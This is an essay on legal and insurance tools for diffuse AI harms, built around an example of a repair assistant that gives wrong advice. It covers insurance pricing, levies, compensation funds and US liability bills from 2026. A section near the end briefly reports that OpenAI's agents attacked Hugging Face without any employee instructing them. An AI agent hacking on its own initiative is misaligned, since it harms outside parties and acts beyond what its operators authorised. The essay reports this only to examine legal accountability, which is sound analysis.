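Mandatory disclosure can discourage research even without fines. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell have pointed out that a company has more to gain from studying its product when disclosure is voluntary, because it can advertise good results and withhold bad ones. A law can avoid this problem by requiring testing as well as publication of the results. The developer should not choose the questions, since it could pick easy ones. An independent auditor could instead put a new set of 1,000 repair questions to the assistant every six months, and the developer would have to publish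 the score.

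## Using insurance and compensation funds

An insurer that covers a developer's damages has a financial reason to find out how often an assistant names the wrong part. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites an estimate that liability insurers make about 90% of all payments to people with injury claims, so the threat of lawsuits affects many companies mainly through their premiums. Some scholars therefore hope that insurers could supervise AI developers. Compensation funds, by contrast, pay people without proof that anyone was careless, and a law can require an industry to finance them even if nobody would ever sue.

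### How an insurer can make a company more careful

Insurance by itself can make a company careless, because a company that no longer pays for accidents has less reason to prevent them. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers counter it by making customers pay the first part of each loss, charging riskier customers more, and inspecting them. They can also refuse cover to anyone who skips a basic precaution, or exclude a particular risk from the policy.

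American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers to inspect the US nuclear plants it covers, and it adjusts each plant's premium based on their findings. According to Trout and colleagues, safety reports can change a nuclear premium by up to about 40%. Monitoring also seems to make drivers safer. In a US study described by Trout, people who let their insurer track their driving in return for a possible discount became 30% safer, though they were already safer than average.

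An insurer could treat the repair assistant in the same way. It could ask the assistant 1,000 repair questions, charge a higher premium if many answers were wrong, and refuse to cover advice about gas boilers until the developer had tested that advice.

If the law worked better and the spare-part developer had a 50% chance of having to pay the $30 million, full cover for an untested assistant would cost $15 million, excluding the insurer's costs and profit.

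| Insurance | Developer's cost if it tests | Developer's cost if it doesn't |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | $10 million | $15 million |
| Full cover at one price for everybody | $25 million | $15 million |
| Full cover at a price that depends on testing | $10 million | $15 million |

If insurers charge every developer the same premium, insurance removes developers' reason to test. Basing the premium on testing restores that reason, but it makes developers no more careful than they would have been without insurance.

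### When insurance improves on liability alone

Trout's model uses as its baseline the care companies would take if liability worked as the law intends. In practice, companies are often less careful than this, and insurance adds moral hazard because they have less reason to avoid losses that the insurer will cover. The insurer's inspections, conditions and differences in premiums encourage more care. Insurance reduces harm overall only if this effect outweighs the moral hazard, which requires the company's own incentives to be inadequate in a way the insurer can correct.

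In the standard example, a start-up has $12 million in assets and an AI assistant that, if untested, has a 50% chance of leading to a $30 million judgment. The start-up can lose only the $12 million it has, so its expected loss is $6 million. Testing would cost $10 million, so it skips the testing. If the law required full insurance cover, an insurer would charge $15 million to cover the untested assistant, which the start-up couldn't pay, and very little to cover a tested one. The start-up would have to test the assistant or keep it off the market.

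Trout thinks the richest AI developers could survive a $20 billion judgment but may still take too little care for other reasons. They are racing for customers, their competitors can copy their safety research, and a disaster at one company would damage the reputations of all of them. Start-up founders also tend to be overconfident about rare risks.

Insurers have more practice with serious accidents than with small, widespread harms. A 1981 study calculated from nuclear insurance premiums that insurers expected serious reactor damage about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years, and later accident records were closer to the insurers' figure.

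Trout expects the most from a single specialist insurer that covers a few developers for very large sums. Inspecting a few big customers costs little compared with what the insurer could lose, and no rival can undercut it after it has paid for safety research. Clear or strict liability also helps, because the insurer then has less to gain from arguing about fault. The argument is therefore strongest for catastrophes that harm outsiders. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance but did not fund the article.

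### The spare-part developer's premium

Trout's examples of small, frequent accidents include a consumer who suffers minor harm after taking faulty advice from an AI model. Trout sees little room for insurers to improve safety in such cases, partly because customers already punish companies for unsafe products. It is doubtful that the spare-part users would do so, since most of them don't know that the assistant was to blame. Trout also finds, in reviewing the research, that companies tend to take too little care when customers cannot judge a product's safety.

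The conclusion still holds because the insurer covers so little liability. A 10% chance of paying $30 million is an expected liability of $3 million. Insurers typically aim to pay out 40% to 60% of their premiums in claims, so the premium might be $5 million. A 40% discount, about the largest difference in nuclear insurance, would save the developer $2 million. Even free insurance would save it only $5 million, which is half the cost of testing. The developer could also drop the policy and bear the $3 million expected liability itself.

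**Liability insurance can only pass on legal exposure that a company already has.** Trout accepts this limit, writing that regulation by insurance "always struggles with diffuse harms". If lawmakers made users' claims so much easier that the chance of a payout rose to 50%, the insurer could offer a discount large enough to pay for testing.

In Trout's reading of the research, pollution insurance appears to reduce large accidents such as oil spills, but for frequent, minor pollution it has a weak benefit at best and sometimes makes matters worse.

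### What insurers cover in 2026

Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so a company could argue that its ordinary insurance covered AI losses. Insurers are now ending this "silent" cover, mostly through exclusions, according to the law firm Fenwick. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability insurance. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers have asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damage, and regulators approved more than 80% of these requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

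W.R. Berkley's exclusion goes further. According to the newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence, it removes coverage for any claim arising from anyone's use, deployment or development of AI, and it applies to insurance for company directors and for professional mistakes. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG has also drafted an exclusion but told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" the exclusion immediately. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was still in policies that did not mention AI.

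General liability policies mainly cover injuries and damaged property, so the standard exclusion would make little difference to someone who wasted $30. An exclusion from professional liability insurance could matter more. A rich developer might become more careful if it had to pay for its own mistakes. But if the losses came from a repair app made by a small company with no insurance and little money, users might win in court and still get very little.

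Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business AI deployments. A flaw in one model could lead to claims against thousands of an insurer's customers at once, whereas house fires mostly happen one at a time. Trout and colleagues therefore suggest that ordinary AI policies should exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, including false answers. Such a policy would not pay if the repair app had passed on a mistake from a model that the app's maker had licensed.

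Even a policy that covers bad advice may not cover many small losses. Suppose the policyholder has to bear the first $10,000 of each loss. The insurer pays nothing if each misled user's $30 counts as a separate loss, but nearly the whole $30 million if they all count as one. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies state whether similar false answers count as one loss.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that some threats were explicitly covered, some were silently covered, some were excluded, and some lay outside what private insurance normally handles. Specialist insurers now sell AI policies with limits of up to $50 million, which would be enough for the spare-part example. Armilla AI bases its terms and prices partly on measurements of a model's performance, according to its paper *The Next Guardrail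 for AI Is the Insurance Market*.

Allen (2026) says in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, that insurers are retreating from AI because they cannot see or verify how their customers manage AI risk. Allen proposes four government measures to build up the AI insurance market, including a national incident database. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues that insurers should make good risk management a condition of full cover instead of excluding AI.

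Trout and colleagues offer the most detailed plan. They think policies worth billions of dollars are possible by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. Because AI changes too quickly for past claims to be a reliable guide, they would have insurers test each system under realistic conditions and track how much customers use it. In simplified form, the starting point for a premium is

expected claims = amount of use × chance of an error × cost per error

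The tests could reveal the spare-part assistant's errors, but the formula includes only what each error costs the insurer. If only one misled user in ten gets paid, a $30 mistake costs the insurer an average of $3, and the premium reflects only a tenth of the harm.

### Why insurers may prefer lawyers to safety engineers

A liability insurer can reduce its losses by preventing harm or by making harm harder to prove. Cyber insurance, which covers hacking and data breaches, provides evidence of both.

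Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods conducted more than 60 interviews with lawyers, insurers, investigators and others who deal with data breaches. They found a lawyer often takes charge of the investigation of a breach so that its findings stay confidential. Lawyers told investigators not to recommend security improvements and, increasingly, not to write a final report, in case someone suing the company obtained it. The company may then not learn how to prevent the next breach. Trout and colleagues see no reason to think AI insurance will avoid this problem.

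The spare-part developer's insurer would face the same temptation. Suppose a lawyer charging $200,000 could keep enough evidence out of court to cut the chance of paying from 10% to 5%. That would save the insurer $1.5 million on average, while $10 million of testing would save it at most $3 million. Strict liability would make evidence of carelessness less important, but the insurer would still gain from hiding evidence that the assistant caused the losses.

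Cyber insurers have also improved their customers' security. Many now require multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to their phone. Trout and colleagues think insurers could have required this much sooner, which would have limited the wave of ransomware attacks that pushed up premiums in 2020 and 2021. Allen is more critical, pointing out that cyber insurance took about 20 years to develop and that insurers never built a way to verify customers' security.

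### The case for and against compulsory cover

The companies that most need insurance may be the least likely to buy it. A start-up that would go bankrupt anyway gains little from a policy that protects other people, and an overconfident founder sees no need for one. Compulsory insurance would cover these companies and ensure that victims who won in court could collect their money.

Some scholars want the state to license private organisations that compete to certify AI developers. Weil (2026) objects in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that developers would choose their own auditors, whereas an insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay for it. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, recommended compulsory insurance for certain AI applications together with strict liability for some harms. Combining the two makes sense because compulsory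 insurance achieves little if the company is unlikely to be liable.

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers will price AI cover in a way that encourages companies to reduce risks. In a reply for the Institute for Law & AI, Trout argues that government intervention could make insurance work better. In a longer article, Trout concedes that insurers may have to base premiums on crude measures such as a company's size and industry. Such premiums could discourage a company from offering a risky product widely, but would not reward it for making the product safer.

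Trout opposes requiring many companies to insure many kinds of harm for around $100 million each, because insurers would put little work into each policy and wait for claims, and the largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout would instead require only the leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes from a financially strong outside insurer. Commercial insurers probably wouldn't offer much more than $500 million, so the developers might have to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers.

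The narrow insurance requirement that Trout favours would not cover the spare-part users, though the broad one Trout rejects would. If the users somehow won in court, compulsory insurance would help them collect from a small company, but it would do almost nothing to make a large developer test its AI.

### The US vaccine injury programme

In the 1980s, lawsuits drove several vaccine manufacturers out of the US market. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a compensation programme that pays injured people without requiring proof that a manufacturer was careless. The programme is funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine protects against, so the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine carries a tax of $2.25.

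An official table lists injuries and how soon after vaccination they must appear. If someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus vaccine, for example, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. People whose injury is not in the table have to prove that the vaccine caused it.

About 60% of the vaccine compensation programme's awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury (Hilbert, 2026, *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*). Hilbert suggests the programme as one possible model for AI because AI harms involve similar uncertainty about causes.

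The programme deals with large losses, though. By 2025 it had paid more than $5 billion on about 12,000 claims, an average of over $400,000 each including lawyers' fees. To qualify, the effects of an injury generally have to last more than six months, unless the person died or needed surgery in hospital. A special court handles the claims and often takes years to decide them, which is too long for a $30 claim.

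The tax also gives manufacturers no reason to make vaccines safer. Until Congress switched to the flat rate in 1997, the tax was higher for vaccines it considered riskier: $4.56 a dose for the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and 29 cents for polio. Even those rates depended on the type of vaccine, so a company could not lower its tax by making a safer version than its competitors. The programme also shields manufacturers from most lawsuits. That is easier to accept for vaccines, which the Food and Drug Administration checks before they go on sale, than it would be for a repair assistant that no regulator has tested.

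### The nuclear industry's shared pool

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, US nuclear operators pay most of the compensation for an accident only after it happens. Each power plant site must carry $500 million of liability insurance. If damages exceed that amount, the operators of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With roughly 95 reactors, this provides up to about $15 billion more.

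Sharing the cost this way weakens each operator's incentive to prevent accidents. If an accident caused $5 billion of damage, insurance would pay the first $500 million and the operators would split the other $4.5 billion. Each operator, including the one responsible, would contribute about $47 million per reactor. But this also gives every operator a reason to worry about carelessness at other plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up an institute that inspects its members' plants. The insurance for the first $500 million gives operators a separate incentive, since its price depends on inspections.

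Insurers paid about $71 million in settlements and legal costs over Three Mile Island, so the other operators did not have to contribute. About 2,000 people also sued over illnesses they blamed on radiation from the plant. In 1996 a federal judge threw out their claims for lack of evidence, and an appeals court upheld the decision for the ten people whose cases had served as tests. The shared pool could not help people who could not prove what had made them ill.

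### What an AI levy would look like

A levy on AI developers could use both the vaccine programme's advance charge and its presumption of causation. Unlike an insurance premium, the charge would not depend on how likely people were to sue. A public authority would choose types of advice that often cost people money, charge developers for each question asking for such advice, and put the money into a fund.

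Presuming causation would entitle all 5 million spare-part users to a payment. The fund could match the total harm by paying each user $6, but checking each claim might cost more than that. An automatic payment would be cheaper, or the fund could spend the money on free repair advice.

The effect on developers depends on how the authority sets the rate. Suppose ten developers each answer 100 million repair questions a year, and each untested assistant causes $30 million of harm. A levy of 30 cents a question raises $300 million, which matches the total harm. One developer then spends $10 million on testing and eliminates the harm from its assistant.

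| How the authority sets the rate | Levy before testing | Levy after testing | Saving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed at 30 cents | $30 million | $30 million | $0 |
| Same for everybody, reset to match total harm | $30 million | $27 million | $3 million |
| Based on each developer's own harm | $30 million | $0 | $30 million |

A levy with a fixed rate compensates users but does not make anyone test. Resetting the rate each year is not enough either, because a developer gets only a tenth of the benefit of its own testing. If all ten developers tested, each would spend $10 million and save $30 million, yet none has a financial reason to test first. A mutual they all had to join could solve this by requiring every member to test, much as nuclear operators inspect one another. A flat levy might also make developers raise their prices, which would discourage people from using good assistants as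 well as bad ones.

Evidence from underground fuel tanks in the US suggests that charging by risk works better. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found that replacing a state compensation fund with private insurance, which charged tank owners according to risk, reduced the frequency of costly leaks by more than 20%.

For an AI developer, a risk-rated levy could use the formula

levy per question = (wrong purchases per question with the assistant − wrong purchases per question without it) × average loss

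With 5 million wrong purchases among 100 million questions, the first rate is 5%. The second is 4%, because 4 million users would have bought the wrong part anyway. Multiplying the difference of one percentage point by $30 gives a levy of 30 cents per question.

An authority could easily test how often the assistant names the wrong part. It would be much harder to find out how often users follow the advice, what they would have bought otherwise, and how much they lose. Nobody routinely collects this information.

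The levy could be quite inaccurate and still work. If the authority estimated only half of the harm, an untested assistant would cost its developer $15 million in levies, so testing would still save money. Testing would stop saving money if the estimate fell below $10 million. The estimate must be more accurate when a precaution costs nearly as much as the harm it prevents.

Under workers' compensation, a no-fault system, insurers can count injuries because workers usually know when they have been injured on the job and report it. In the US, larger employers' premiums depend partly on their own workers' past claims. Trout and colleagues report that workplace injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after states had made this insurance compulsory, though they also credit better technology and safety practices.

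A levy for personal information in training data would be even harder to set, because someone whose résumé is in a dataset may have lost nothing that an authority could put a price on. Lawmakers could choose an amount per record, which would give developers a reason to remove personal data they didn't need. But that amount would be a political decision about what privacy is worth, not an estimate of anyone's loss.

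## Choosing and combining the instruments

A risk-rated levy would make the spare-part developer test its assistant, and so would a large enough fine or a reliable system of proportional damages. A legislator who has to choose among them could take four steps:

1. Decide whether companies should pay after the harm or follow rules set beforehand.
2. Pick an instrument that somebody has a reason to use and can prove a case under.
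3. Add up everything a company would pay for the same harm.
4. Check which existing claims the new law would remove.

### Liability or regulation

The economist Steven Shavell worked out the standard way to take the first step. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares the two approaches with four tests:

- Who knows more about the risk? If the company does, it should choose its own precautions, which favours liability.
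- Could the company pay for all the harm? If not, the threat of damages is too weak, and a rule may work better.
- Might the company escape a lawsuit? If victims don't know who harmed them or can't prove it, this also favours regulation.
- What does administration cost? Officials have to check companies that never harm anyone, while courts act only after something has gone wrong, so this often favours liability.

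In a later paper, *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, Shavell explains that a negligence rule is cheaper to enforce than regulation because a court examines a company's care only if harm occurs. With diffuse harms, though, much of the saving comes from cases that never start because nobody noticed the harm.

The tests can conflict. For diffuse harms, the chance of escaping a lawsuit should usually count most, because a company that nobody sues has little reason to use its better knowledge. Polluters can escape lawsuits too, because each victim may suffer only a little, illness may appear years later, and the proof is often statistical. Shavell concluded in 1984 that serious hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation.

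### Applying the tests to three harms

The spare-part developer knows best how to improve its assistant, but a regulator can measure the error rate as well as the developer can. The law could therefore set a maximum error rate and let the developer decide how to meet it. A large developer could pay $30 million, but a start-up might not be able to, and either would almost certainly escape a lawsuit.

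A testing rule is also affordable to administer. Suppose it costs a regulator $100,000 to test one assistant, and one assistant in 50 causes $30 million of harm. Testing all 50 costs $5 million and fixing the bad one costs its developer $10 million, so society saves $15 million. Testing every assistant would stop being worthwhile if fewer than one in 200 were bad, but the regulator could then test only the most popular. The best choice here is a testing rule backed by fines, though someone whose kitchen floods because of bad advice should still be able to sue.

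Unlicensed use of creative work is better suited to liability. The developer knows what it copied and the owners know what they charge for a licence, while a regulator knows little about either. Leading developers can also pay reasonable sums. Whether they escape liability depends on records. Owners claimed over 90% of the works in the Anthropic settlement because there was a list of them, but without such a list a writer may be unable to prove that their work was copied. A searchable index of the works used, combined with class actions, would solve much of this problem.

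Lawmakers first have to decide whether training on a work without permission is unlawful. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would remove the fair use defence for training, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Another bill, described in *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* from Senator Josh Hawley's office, would let creators sue over such training. Richard Blumenthal, its Democratic co-sponsor, argues there against "relying on government enforcement alone". If no single work affected a developer's revenue, ordinary damages would be zero, so the law would also have to set a sum per work.

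Biased hiring software calls for both audits and lawsuits. Lost wages may justify a lawsuit, and a large vendor can pay damages. But most applicants will never suspect bias, because they see only a rejection while the vendor and the employers have the data. An audit can compare thousands of applicants at once, whereas a trial about each rejection would be very expensive. So the law should require audits for bias, including age bias, and let applicants sue over what the audits find.

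AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* argues that courts should apply existing discrimination law the same way whether a person or a machine made the decision. That is reasonable for deciding what counts as discrimination, but it gives applicants no evidence that discrimination occurred. Applicants also should not have to depend on officials to bring their cases. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that disadvantage a group unintentionally, which is how hiring software would often discriminate. Applicants can still bring such cases themselves.

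The table compares the instruments when individual losses are small.

| Instrument | What someone has to prove | Who starts the process | Who gets the money | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual lawsuit | The company caused this person's loss | The injured person | That person | It costs more than it can recover |
| Class action | Facts common to the class, and usually that each member lost something | A few members and their lawyers | Members and lawyers, sometimes charities | Nobody can tell which members lost money |
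| Suit for the public | Usually a breach of consumer law | An attorney general or approved association | Often the state, sometimes consumers | Officials and associations pursue other cases |
| Fine | Breach of a specific duty | A regulator | The state | No duty covers the harm, or the fine is too low |
| Disclosure duty | The company hid or misstated something | The company, by reporting | Nobody, unless there is a penalty | The reports don't measure the harm |
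| Liability insurance | Whatever the claim against the company requires | The person making the claim | People with successful claims | The company had little liability to insure |
| Fund paid for by a levy | Membership of the affected group | A public authority | Members of the group | The levy ignores each developer's own error rate |

### Using several instruments together

Disclosure strengthens most of the other instruments. Suppose a published audit shows that hiring software recommends older applicants a quarter less often than younger ones. An attorney general could use the audit to demand the scoring records, and applicants could then use those records in their own case. Blackburn's draft would let copyright owners use subpoenas to find out which of their works a developer had trained on. It would also require providers of high-risk systems to send the FTC a yearly independent audit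 for bias and viewpoint discrimination.

Rules and liability can also make up for each other's weaknesses. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumes that regulators don't know enough about each company's risks and that companies may escape lawsuits or be unable to pay. If a country uses both, the regulator can set a lower standard than it would need if nobody could sue, because liability gives riskier companies a reason to do more than the standard requires.

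With diffuse harms, however, a low standard may be all that people get. Suppose basic tests cost the spare-part developer $4 million and prevent $20 million of harm, and further tests cost $6 million and prevent the other $10 million. A regulator that relied on liability might require only the basic tests. The developer would then run the further tests only if it expected to pay for more than 60% of the remaining harm. If it expected to pay for 10%, it would save $6 million by skipping them and lose $1 million in damages. **A legislator should lower a safety standard because of liability only if people are actually likely to sue.**

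### Charging twice for one harm

A company can also end up paying too much. Suppose the spare-part developer expects to pay $30 million in proportional damages for $30 million of harm, and another $30 million in fines. If testing costs $10 million, the developer has reason to test with or without the fines. But if the only way to prevent the harm cost $45 million, the fines would give the developer reason to spend more on prevention than the harm itself amounts to.

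To avoid this, the fine should cover only the harm that damages leave unpaid:

F = (H − D) / p

H is the total harm, D is what the developer can expect to pay in damages, and p is the chance of a fine. If the total harm is $30 million, expected damages are $12 million, and the chance of a fine is 10%, the fine should be $180 million instead of $300 million. The developer then expects to pay $12 million in damages and $18 million in fines, which together equal the harm.

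Subtracting the fine from the damages afterwards would be a mistake, as it would leave the users with nothing. A $300 million fine is set at ten times the harm because the developer usually escapes detection. The regulator could instead pass part of the fine on to the users, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission has been able to do for investors since 2002.

A company that pays twice for similar conduct isn't always paying twice for the same harm. Meta paid both the state of Texas and Facebook users in Illinois over facial recognition, but the payments concerned different people's photos. For most diffuse harms, double charging is a smaller danger than no payment. Fixed damages are the main exception, because they can add up to far more than the harm, and any fine would add to the excess.

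### Laws that remove liability

New regulation can leave people worse off if it takes away their right to sue. A compliance defence can do this by protecting a company from liability if it followed the regulations. Pre-emption can also do this, because it means federal law displaces state law, sometimes including the law under which people sue.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that because courts make mistakes, companies can't predict when they will lose, and this risk discourages useful new products. They argue that safety standards set in advance reduce the risk, and conclude that a company that meets the standard should sometimes face no tort liability and sometimes only lower penalties.

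This trade makes sense if the regulator has really examined the product. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a man injured when a heart catheter burst could not sue the manufacturer under state law, because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device. The agency spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application of that kind. No US agency has to approve a repair assistant before it goes on sale, so a similar defence would protect its developer without requiring any such review.

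California's proposed SB 813 would have private organisations certify AI models and would shield certified models from claims for personal injury and property damage. Material Tech's *Who's Liable for AI Harms?* objects that this removes companies' main incentive to make their systems safe before release. The spare-part users would keep their claims because they lost only money, but those claims aren't worth bringing anyway. The owner of the flooded kitchen could lose a much better claim, even if the certifier had never tested the model's repair advice. A narrower defence would cover only the risks that the certifier had tested.

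Pre-emption can do the same damage on a larger scale. Suppose the spare-part developer expects lawsuits in state courts to cost it $12 million if it doesn't test, so it spends $10 million on testing. Congress then blocks the lawsuits and creates a federal fine of at most $1 million, with a 10% chance of detection. Even with the new federal law, the developer's expected payment falls to at most $100,000, and it stops testing.

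The White House's framework for AI legislation recommends barring states from holding developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their systems, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* This would not affect the spare-part users, since nobody misused the assistant. But if a criminal used a model to cheat a million people out of $30 each and then disappeared, the developer might not be liable even under today's law, and under the framework no state could make it liable. Blackburn's draft is more carefully written. Parts of it override conflicting state laws, but a general clause preserves common law and other laws that don't single out AI, as Barnes & Thornburg explain.

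### The Trump administration's case for liability

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that making AI companies "liable for what they build and generate" would do most to keep AI safe, Stanciuc reports. Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to Eastland. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Bessent also refused to give AI companies a "liability shield". His examples were a 10% chance of extinction and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

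Shavell's knowledge test gives this position some support, because developers understand their models better than officials do. Companies may also come to control the agencies that regulate them. The Republican senator Josh Hawley raised this risk at a 2023 hearing and suggested letting people sue instead. *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the exchange.

But the administration has not relied on liability alone. On 9 October its new Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair any harm. This is effectively a duty to disclose, though the consequences of ignoring it are unspecified. The administration's proposal to limit state liability for misuse is in some tension with Bessent's promise not to shield anyone.

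Most of the legal experts' doubts concern agents that act on their own. Prosecutors using the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, must prove that someone knowingly gained unauthorised access, but no employee told OpenAI's agents to hack anyone. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, would not expect charges under the current law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson also interviewed, thinks that after several such attacks a company can hardly say it didn't know. The law professor Gabriel Weil told Bloomberg that no one might be liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a human did it.

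Product liability is uncertain too. Developers argue that state product liability laws don't apply to them, and courts are unsure whether AI models are products, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026). A more basic obstacle for small losses is that in most of the US these laws cover injuries and damaged property but not purely financial loss, as The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* points out. Even if courts settled all these questions in the victims' favour, a spare-part user's claim would still be worth $6.

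The administration's position is stronger where consumer law applies. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has brought several cases against AI companies, told Axios that existing consumer protection and product liability law can deal with much of the problem. The states suing OpenAI for deceptive advertising are already testing that claim. But in such suits they can punish a developer only for misleading people, and a developer that admits it never tested its assistant may not have misled anyone.

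Marcus objects to choosing between liability and regulation, pointing out that aviation has and needs both. At the 2023 hearing, he told Hawley that lawsuits can take a decade or more and that the law has no good way to deal with "wholesale misinformation" as opposed to individual pieces of it. His point about misinformation is the part of the debate closest to diffuse harm, since billions of false posts could do great damage even if no single post did enough to justify a lawsuit.

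### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Hawley now wants new rules as well as lawsuits. At the start of October 2026, he and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the hacking law. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes separate tests for operators and developers. Operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would face the same liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy says executives could go to prison.

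The words "should have known" address the problem of intent, because a developer could no longer defend itself by saying that nobody had told the agent to attack.

The bill covers only hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*), so it would do nothing about wrong spare parts, unlicensed training or biased hiring software. It could help with one kind of diffuse harm, where an agent breaks into a company and steals the records of a million people who each lose little. An attorney general could then act for all of them. Private lawsuits would be harder because the existing hacking law normally requires at least $5,000 of losses within a year, although victims may be able to combine their losses.

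Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, went a little further at a Senate hearing on 30 September. He suggested that the FTC's ban on unfair and deceptive practices and state tort law could already be used against AI companies, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He also proposed letting consumers sue over cyberattacks by AI agents, with strict liability for serious physical injury or death, LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. These ideas mostly concern severe harm too, but Ohm also called for a comprehensive federal privacy law. Such a law could help the person whose résumé is in a training dataset if it restricted the collection of personal data and gave someone the power to enforce the restriction.

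Blackburn's draft comes closer to covering the spare-part users than the Hawley-Murphy bill. It includes financial harm, makes developers strictly liable in some cases, and would bar them from enforcing terms that waive users' rights. The AI LEAD Act has similar advantages, and under the CLAIM Act third parties would not have to prove carelessness. But users would still have to show that the assistant caused their loss, and none of these proposals would require anyone to measure how often the assistant recommends the wrong part.
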